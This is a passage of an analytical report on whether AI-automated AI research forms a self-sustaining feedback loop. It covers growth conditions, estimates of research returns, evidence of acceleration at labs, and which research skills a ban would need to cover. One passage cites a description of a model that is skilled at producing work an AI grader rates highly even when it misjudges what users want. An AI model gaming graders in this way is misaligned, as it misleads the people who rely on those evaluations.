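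No particular level of AI ability therefore marks the point where the loop takes hold. It could take hold at one company but not at another with the same model, because the first is better at putting the model's ideas to use. This is awkward for rules such as OpenAI's Critical level, because one of the signs of that level depends on what the model can do.

Fast progress is also an unreliable sign that the loop can sustain itself. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its research effort uses up the easy ideas twice as fast but also gets the benefits of its AI twice as fast, so progress speeds up and the reproduction number does not change. A company with enough people and chips could therefore improve its models very quickly while its loop remained too weak to sustain itself. Even in a scenario where the number never reaches 1, feedback brings Burtsev's illustrative threshold for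 human-level AI forward from 24 years to about 21.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first grow so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. If the reproduction number is 1.1 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, each gain grows by at most 10% per cycle, or 21% a year, however much the company spends.

METR's October finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace is therefore compatible with a reproduction number above or below 1. Comparing successive models to see whether each gain in research ability contributes more to the next gain than the previous one did would provide better evidence. Burtsev says that measuring this directly is the main empirical task and that the scenarios are demonstrations rather than forecasts.

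### Several laboratories, one loop

Improvements also spread between companies through published papers, shared software, new hires and access to the same models. Burtsev extends the model to include this spread, and the result is a problem for any rule that treats each company separately.

Two laboratories that learn from each other could sustain compounding gains even if neither could do so alone. For example, if each unit of gain at one laboratory leads to 0.7 units there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other, one unit becomes 1.1 units after one cycle and 1.21 after two, and the total keeps growing. If the laboratories stopped learning from each other, each unit would lead to only 0.7 units in the next cycle, and the gains would die away.

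Burtsev compares three hypothetical research environments. The most open one has the shortest gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, at 2.8 years, although its three laboratories are each below the threshold and put in only 80% of the reference level of effort. When the laboratories keep most of their findings to themselves, the gap is 6.1 years, even though one starts right at the threshold and all put in more effort. The figures depend on Burtsev's inputs, but the mechanism does not require unusual inputs.

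OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for their own models or progress. All three could truthfully report that they were below the point of self-sustaining acceleration while the industry as a whole was above it. A ban on gains in research ability would have the same weakness if it judged each company separately and ignored what companies learned from one another.

### The loop through revenue

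The most damaging objection to the formal case is that it assumes chips are held fixed, which companies do not do. Money that AI earns through ordinary skills, like the profits from the drug candidate, can buy chips and data for the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this. Let y be the percentage rise in economic output from a 1% rise in AI capability. Let t be the percentage rise in capability from 1% more training chips and data, and let x be the percentage rise in the rate of algorithmic improvement from 1% more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. Assuming that chips and data grow in step with output, progress accelerates when

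(m × n ÷ β) + (y × t) + (m × y × x ÷ β) > 1

The first term is a rearranged form of the research loop. The second represents buying training chips and data, which improves the next model without new algorithms. The third represents using revenue to buy chips for AI research that finds better algorithms.

In the earlier made-up example, n is 0.56 and the first term is 0.7, so the research loop fades by itself when chips are held fixed. Suppose now that y is 0.4, t is 0.5 and x is 0.3. The second term adds 0.2 and the third adds 0.15, which brings the total to 1.05. Because the total is above 1, the same limit is no longer strict enough.

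Output in this condition can refer to a whole economy or to a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think the company version is obviously under way, although outside investors still finance most of what AI companies spend. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the loops reinforce each other. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors is enough for explosive growth within six years. Because this scenario includes full automation of software research, it does not show that the economic loop could produce explosive growth without it.

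The usual reply is that economic loops are slower. Cunningham and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving them out of their main calculation, though they do not estimate how much slower they are. Ord's examples of feedback loops suggest that the difference could be very large. Rewriting the software that lets a model use tools and check its work can take seconds. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord adds that the fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon because they change so little of the system. That leaves research on training as the loop that is both fairly quick and able to produce large improvements.

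How good the reply is depends on what the ban is for. If the worry is that AI will improve faster than safety researchers and governments can respond, a loop that takes months is more dangerous than one that has to wait for new factories and power stations, so it makes sense to target the skills that drive the faster loop. But the economic loop still adds to the total feedback, even if it is slower. It also isn't always slow for a single company, which can use its revenue to rent existing chips. Its rivals then can't use those chips, so renting speeds up the leader more than the field until someone builds more.

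## Are the returns high enough today for the loop to sustain itself?

The best current estimate is that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the estimate is rough, and a defensible change to one input can reverse the conclusion. Earlier work used the history of software to predict what would happen once AI did all the research. More recent work tries to measure the loop as it is now, with people still doing part of the research.

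### The record from older software

Most later work relies on estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers test proposed changes before adopting them. They measured research effort by the number of tests, and research output by how much extra computing time would have produced the same gains in playing strength. They estimated the returns to research, r, at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold of 1, though a value slightly above 1 would also fit the data.

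Other kinds of software lack such detailed records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject, so each estimate rests on a single data point. The table shows the central estimates listed in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), with the whole US economy for comparison.

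| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Chess engine | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The software figures are much higher than the figure for the economy, and four of the five exceed 1, though none by a statistically significant margin. For computer vision, the closest of these fields to modern AI, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, gives the chess result the most weight because its data are the best, and does not regard the results as strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion.

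The deeper problem is that nobody knows what to count as research effort. For a chess engine, it could be the people working on the best engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count grows much faster than the broad one, which gives a lower r for the same progress. The same problem arises for language models, because a company's headcount leaves out the academics whose ideas it uses. Erdil and colleagues report that often none of the available measures of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference.

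### From chess engines to automated researchers

These figures need adjusting to give an r for AI research. Eth and Davidson started with the 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to a best guess of 1 to 4, because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run and the benefits of models becoming more capable as well as cheaper. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing, and a loop running on a fixed number of chips wouldn't have that help.

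Forethought's simulation of August 2025 put a number on each adjustment:

- from 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models
- from 2.8 to 4, for improvements made after the main training run
- from 4 to 3, because the computing power for experiments stops growing
- from 3 to 1.7, because researchers no longer get the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware
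- from 1.7 to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by 2030

The final 1.2 depends more on these judgements than on the original measurement. In the third step, for example, Forethought cut r to three quarters of its value to account for holding experimental compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share reflects how much researchers contribute, this step should instead cut r to a third of its value. With the other steps unchanged, the final figure would then be about 0.5. How far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips is still in dispute.

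Forethought then simulated what would happen if a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. It found a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Forethought assumed that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range is above 1, so its estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates follows directly from that assumption. Forethought itself puts little faith in the specific numbers.

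AI software could still improve quickly after full automation if r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. AI could therefore improve faster than governments and safety researchers can respond, even if the loop does not sustain itself.

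More historical data probably won't settle the value of r. Staff, chips and algorithms have all grown together, so the record can't show what would happen if the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. A company could separate these causes by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. Even a good experiment might mislead if its findings held only for small models, and few organisations can afford to test ideas at the scale of a frontier training run.

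### A calibration for 2026

The most useful recent estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, doesn't assume full automation. By their condition, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

The first is the returns to research, which they put at 1 because they take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year.

The second is how strongly capability responds to efficiency, which they put at about 6.5. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimated this from how ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute. The figure seems reasonable. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- or fivefold, it implies a rise of 16 to 18 points a year, compared with the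 about 14 that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024.

The third number is how much research effort rises with each extra ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculated how high it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%, since one divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

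They then compared this threshold with what Anthropic's staff report. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, staff surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview put their productivity gain at about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. The product is then

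1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

A loop of this strength fades by itself, but it can still speed up progress a great deal if outside inputs such as staff and experimental compute keep growing. Each 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.6% to research effort, which improves the algorithms again. Once growth settles down, the combined effect of these rounds is that algorithms improve 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as they would from the outside inputs alone.

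### How firm is the 0.6?

The fourfold gain is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say so themselves, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Staff also report only how much faster they work, but research needs chips as well as labour. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort.

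The returns to research could easily be higher than 1. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the main training stage. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year that covers every stage of development, which would put the returns at about 2.1. But companies now run many more AI agents in their research, so research effort may be more than tripling each year, which would lower the returns.

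The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have added about 17%.

Recalculating the product with these changes gives very different answers.

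| Assumption | Strength of the loop (above 1 sustains itself) |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.6 |
| Labour is half of research effort | 0.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Both of these | 0.6 |
| The whole productivity gain came in the last eight points | 1.1 |

More recently, Anthropic employees informally put their gain from the latest internal models at about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The rise from 4 to 12 would exceed the 15% threshold only if the models gained fewer than about seven ECI points between the two surveys. The frontier gains seven points in six months at Epoch AI's measured rate, so this comparison couldn't settle the matter even if the surveys were comparable, which they probably aren't.

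Researchers can estimate the third number without surveys by converting the benefit of a smarter AI researcher into an equivalent number of extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues infer from a 2023 study that one more ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. The resulting gain in total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running the copies. If a point is worth 30% more copies, the loop would sustain itself only if AI inference took up more than half of all research spending. If a point is worth 15% more, the loop would fall just short even if inference took up all of it.

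No company publishes that share, but OpenAI reports that the coding part of it grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests the share was tiny until recently. The 2023 study may well understate what extra capability is worth now. But a regulator could at least get the spending figure from a company's accounts, which is easier than judging whether engineers have overestimated their own productivity.

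A METR experiment gives reason to doubt that the loop will strengthen smoothly. In July 2026, its researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people compete publicly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. If agents mostly use up the easy improvements, early productivity gains will overstate how much the agents can contribute later.

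### Has AI progress sped up?

The strongest evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from Anthropic. The company reported a steeper trend for its Mythos models, and METR's October assessment found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

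The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

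Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, but they do show an earlier one. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best models' scores in Epoch AI's figures have risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. The jump coincided with new training methods and heavier use of computing power at the time of answering, and companies didn't need AIs that do research to achieve it. A ban that treated any jump in the trend as proof of a recursive loop would have wrongly applied two years ago.

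Epoch AI also found the 2024 jump on only three of four measures. It did not appear on a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not focused their training on that kind of task. METR measured its doubling largely on tasks with clear answers, so the trend may not extend to choosing what to research.

These findings could both be true. METR saw unreleased models from one company up to October, while the Epoch AI comparison covered public models up to August. If AI research is speeding up first inside the company that uses AI most heavily, the speedup would appear later in public models.

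Google DeepMind's account of its own progress has changed over a few weeks. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes, and its internal capability index was rising steadily. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The internal index is better evidence than an interview remark, and the remark is also consistent with a fairly weak loop, since AI can contribute a lot to a steady rate of progress.

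If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by far more than two. Cotra estimates the multiple by assuming that AI caused most of the speed-up. Overall capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so the algorithms alone must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally to that improvement, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Problems have also become harder since then, which raises the requirement to about ten times. That is close to the 12 times that staff report, though Cotra's result is very uncertain.

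### When do forecasters expect full automation?

Forecasters now expect AI research to be automated sooner than they used to, and AI companies predict some of the earliest dates. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. It also cites a simple METR model that predicts AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

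The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, went further in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a new, unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is wrong, much of the case for the new date fails, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding.

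Forecasters consider acceleration less likely than automation. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely it was that effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These answers predate the events of 2026 and would probably be higher today.

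METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. It changed its view on this several times during the work, as Globaia notes, and may have missed some bottlenecks.

### Acting before the threshold is visible

If the loop's strength is 0.6, a ban meant to stop a self-sustaining acceleration already under way would be premature, because it would give up the benefits of faster research to prevent something that isn't happening yet. If the strength is 1.2, the ban would be late. It is hard to tell from the evidence which case is true, and a government is unlikely to know when the loop becomes self-sustaining.

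Anthropic's threshold shows how slowly the information arrives. The company says it will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress" when AI plausibly makes its overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a public report in August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the report's private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

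METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By METR's latest estimate, the length of task that AI can complete doubles in about that time. In the week of publication, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought, based on public evidence, that it already had.

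A law would take longer than 16 weeks to pass, so lawmakers who want a limit to apply before the loop sustains itself would have to write it while the best estimate is still below 1. They would also have to include a trigger that takes effect without further action from them. IFP's pacing proposal follows this reasoning. IFP adds that setting thresholds in advance could help opposing camps agree, because people who expect the loop to fade would be accepting a limit they think nobody will reach.

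The trigger would have to come well before the 15% mark, since the measurement is uncertain by more than the gap between 9% and 15%. It would also need better data than anyone outside the companies has now. Cunningham and colleagues think the most useful disclosures would be how fast each company's algorithms are improving, how the company divides its research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI inference, and what share of its technical advances AI produces.

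## Which parts of AI research ability drive the loop?

AI research ability consists of several skills, and AI is much better at some than at others, but estimates of the loop's strength treat this ability as a single number. If one missing skill limits how much AI can do with the rest, a ban might need to cover only that skill.

IFP describes the usual division of AI research ability into software engineering and research taste. A longer list of specific skills is more useful here because they affect the next model in different ways.

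| Component | How a gain reaches the next model | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiment code | Researchers can test more ideas | Too few chips to run the tests, or too few ideas worth testing |
| Optimising training and inference code | The same chips can train a stronger model or run more AI researchers | The code approaches the fastest speed the chips allow |
| Building data and training environments | The next model learns from them directly | Real-world records are scarce, or skills learned on checkable tasks do not carry over to others |
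| Designing experiments | Each hour of experimental compute teaches more | Findings from small models fail in the full training run |
| Choosing what to pursue (research taste) | Effort goes to methods good enough for the final training run | It can take months to learn whether a choice was right |
| Judging results | Fewer useless changes get into the final training run | Random variation between runs, or no clear measure of success |
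| Directing long projects | An idea can go from question to tested method without waiting for people | Mistakes accumulate, or people still have to approve each stage |

A training environment is a practice task with a way of scoring the model's attempts. Building training data and environments changes what the next model learns, while most of the other components change how quickly or cheaply researchers find improvements.

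### Why a gain may produce only a spurt

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others. They expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down.

One cause is that code has a maximum possible efficiency. No matter how capable AI becomes, it can at most double the speed of code that already runs at 50% of that maximum, and it can speed up code at 80% by at most 25%. Claude could make Anthropic's test code 52 times faster only because that code started so far below its maximum. Some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have a lot of room to improve.

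The other cause is a bottleneck in something AI does not improve. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, with efficiencies A1 and A2. The cost of each is one divided by its efficiency. The costs add up, so overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose both efficiencies start at 2 and AI improves only the second process.

| A2 | Total cost (1/A1 + 1/A2) | Overall efficiency (A) | Second process's share of the cost |
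|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 1.98 | 1% |

A hundredfold gain in one process does not quite double overall efficiency. The last column is also an elasticity, the percentage rise in overall efficiency from a 1% rise in A2. As this elasticity falls, any loop that runs through the second process weakens. A loop that started at a strength of 1.2 would drop to 0.8, below the threshold, after A2 doubled once. The spurt would then fade unless AI also began to improve the first process.

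The same arithmetic applies to researchers' time. Anthropic describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, and only a fixed number of people can do it, then AI that did everything else instantly would make research 20 times as fast, but no faster until AI took over the last 5%. So a bottleneck can prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow a very large one-time speedup, provided there are enough chips for the experiments.

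### Code and data

AI is strongest at the parts of AI research where a computer can check the answer. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. In one session, Claude investigated a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It traced the problem to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

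AI models still seem to be worse at debugging than at optimisation. Cunningham and colleagues say companies' recent reports show models generally beating people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation task, but solving few of the complex debugging problems. They also expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making inference faster, and less with new network designs, where checking takes many.

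There is far less evidence about data. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on it, and researchers disagree about whether a shortage will hold AI back. Some expect good data to run out. Others argue that most algorithmic progress works by getting more out of the same data, in which case better algorithms would relieve the shortage.

### Designing experiments

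*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best test of experiment design. It separates design from coding by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model under test acts as the researcher, which describes experiments and interprets the results but cannot run code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code.

The test has eight tasks, such as selecting training text or making a model resist adversarial prompts. One sample task, which Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use in the test, is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

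A model's multiplier is the computing time an expert needed to reach a score, divided by the computing time the model needed to match it. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

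The quality of the final result, ignoring how long it took, has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting faster at matching an expert's result, but not at surpassing it.

They also do so without inventing much. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, a few changed the structure of a known component, and none introduced a new component. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Combining known methods seems to be the best approach for anyone who has 40 hours and a clear score.

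Real AI research often lacks a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts also did not attempt the harder version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

### Choosing what to pursue

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model a problem to work on, so their results do not show whether AI can choose a good problem. AI does less well on tests of that skill.

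In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including machine learning systems. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with the papers that people published in 2026. The sources cited in the proposals matched those in the papers about 26% as closely as the papers' sources matched each other. For ideas, the figure was 18%.

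The agents often arrived at the same problems as people, but rarely at the same concrete approaches or research plans. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not eliminate this difference.

The AI proposals that matched no human paper were probably weaker ideas, not missed opportunities. Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the experts rated these lowest. AI proposals compared least favorably with human papers on their chances of success, and most favorably on presentation. This fits earlier work by Si and colleagues, in which AI ideas looked better than human ones at first but lost much of their lead once researchers had carried them out.

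Judging ideas is a different skill from producing them, and AI is not clearly better at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers about which proposal was better in 60% of these pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

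Much of the gap may come from pairs in which both proposals address the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

Other leading models scored lower, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were close to chance although both were among the best at general agentic tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the models' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. A reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and could not search the web.

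*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on smaller choices between two ways to proceed in long research and engineering tasks. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the better option 59.7% of the time. Random answers would score only 25%, because a model had to choose correctly with the options shown in both orders.

Anthropic's comparison of research decisions was also about small choices, such as what to try next when a training run kept crashing. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons in April 2026, all of them taken from moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

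Models seem to do much better when they can try something, see the result and try again than when they must choose a research direction from a description alone. That could be because the two kinds of test measure different skills, or because feedback makes up for weak judgement.

### Judging results and directing long projects

Feedback helps only if the researcher interprets it correctly. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI researcher that mistakes random variation for improvement will add many useless changes to the next training run.

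Good judgement can also make an experiment unnecessary, if the researcher can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate they would close 90% of the gap only in 2030, so they are improving much more slowly at prediction than at experiment design.

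Skill at solving problems does not guarantee this kind of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but often misjudging what the user wanted. The model also seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which would be a serious weakness in a laboratory where AI graded the research.

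In the most impressive long project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97%.

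However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. People also chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. That last limitation matters most for the recursive loop, because a method that works only on small models does not improve the next large one.

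Other projects have gone worse. Cunningham and colleagues report that Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied failed attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. But models are becoming more persistent. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

### Is taste the last bottleneck?

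Evidence from Zhong and colleagues and from Baig and colleagues supports the view that research taste will be the last thing to hold AI back. If so, a ban could cover choosing research directions, designing experiments and judging results, but not coding.

Experiment design may not remain a bottleneck for long. Jaffe and Sherburn find that each extra ECI point improves experiment design by an amount worth 15% more experimental compute. They calculate what this trend would mean if the loop needs each point to raise research effort by about 15% to sustain itself. If a fully automated laboratory splits its spending equally between experiments and AI researchers, and each point is also worth 20% more AI researchers, then each point raises research effort by the average of 15% and 20%. That is 17.5%, which is above the threshold, so the loop would sustain itself.

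If people still account for a third of the spending and the rest is split equally, the total falls to about 12%, and the loop fades. This is only rough support for a ban that keeps people in charge of research. Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculations naive extrapolations because they assume that a trend measured on single chips also holds in frontier laboratories.

They also put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The model's estimate of the chance that improvements in taste alone would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. But this assumes that AI improves at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments, and the tests of choosing problems give little support for that.

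### Can trial and error replace taste?

Anthropic argues that AI could advance quickly without good taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is already good at that. Jaffe and Sherburn's test supports this argument, because neither the human nor the AI submissions included any inventions.

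AI attempts also cost less. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could buy about 30 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt. But most of that saving is in labour. Thirty attempts use 30 times as much chip time as one, and AI companies are short of chips. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn treat experimental taste as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher with half the taste needs twice as long on the same chips to get the same result.

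Repetition has other limits. The progress of METR's agents levelled off when they tried to speed up training, and Zhong and colleagues found that generating more proposals did not much improve coverage of human ideas. Trial and error works well when there is a clear score and enough chips, but it is a poor way to decide what the score should measure.

If this view is right, a ban limited to research taste would fail. An effective ban would have to cover coding, optimisation, running experiments and directing long projects, which are most of what makes AI useful to programmers.

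### Does data work matter most?

A model can learn only from the data and practice tasks it receives, so data may matter more than taste or persistence. According to IFP, data could limit progress if good data runs short, or if gains on checkable tasks such as mathematics don't carry over to messier work. In either case, faster coding would help only a little, and the most valuable AI researcher would be one that could build realistic practice tasks for hard-to-score skills.

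Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview attributes the model's above-trend gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. So in April 2026 a laboratory could produce an unusually large improvement that did not come from AI speeding up research. This does not show that data caused the gains, and that view is hard to test without figures on companies' data spending.

A ban based on this view would cover AI that builds training data and environments for AI research. Companies could easily get around it by buying data from contractors who employ people to make it. The ban would also need to distinguish practice tasks that teach AI research from those that teach medicine or law, although building them may take much the same skill.

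| View | What a ban would have to cover | What it could leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Taste is the last bottleneck | Choosing directions, designing experiments, judging results | Coding, optimisation, most data work |
| Trial and error can replace taste | Coding, optimisation, designing and running experiments, directing long projects | Little that AI researchers use |
| Data work matters most | Building data and training environments for AI research | Coding and optimisation, unless they are used to build the data |

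A government does not have to know which view is right to slow the loop. It can stop AI from doing any essential part of research, so that people have to do that part. The larger that part's share of the work, the smaller the possible speed-up. If people must set the research directions, which is 5% of the work, research can still become up to 20 times as fast. If they must write the code, which is 60% of the work, it can become at most 1.7 times as fast. A ban that only stops AI from setting directions does less harm to other uses of AI, but it allows a much larger speed-up.

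## Are gains in coding and mathematics already gains in AI research?

AI researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing code, so a model that codes better is, to some extent, a better AI researcher. A ban on gains in research ability that covers coding would apply to almost every new general-purpose model, because programming is one of the main things customers use them for. But exempting coding may leave out the main way in which AI has helped AI research so far.

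The problem is milder for mathematics. Few AI researchers prove theorems at work, but companies train models on mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and this training may also improve other skills.

### What better coding has done for AI companies

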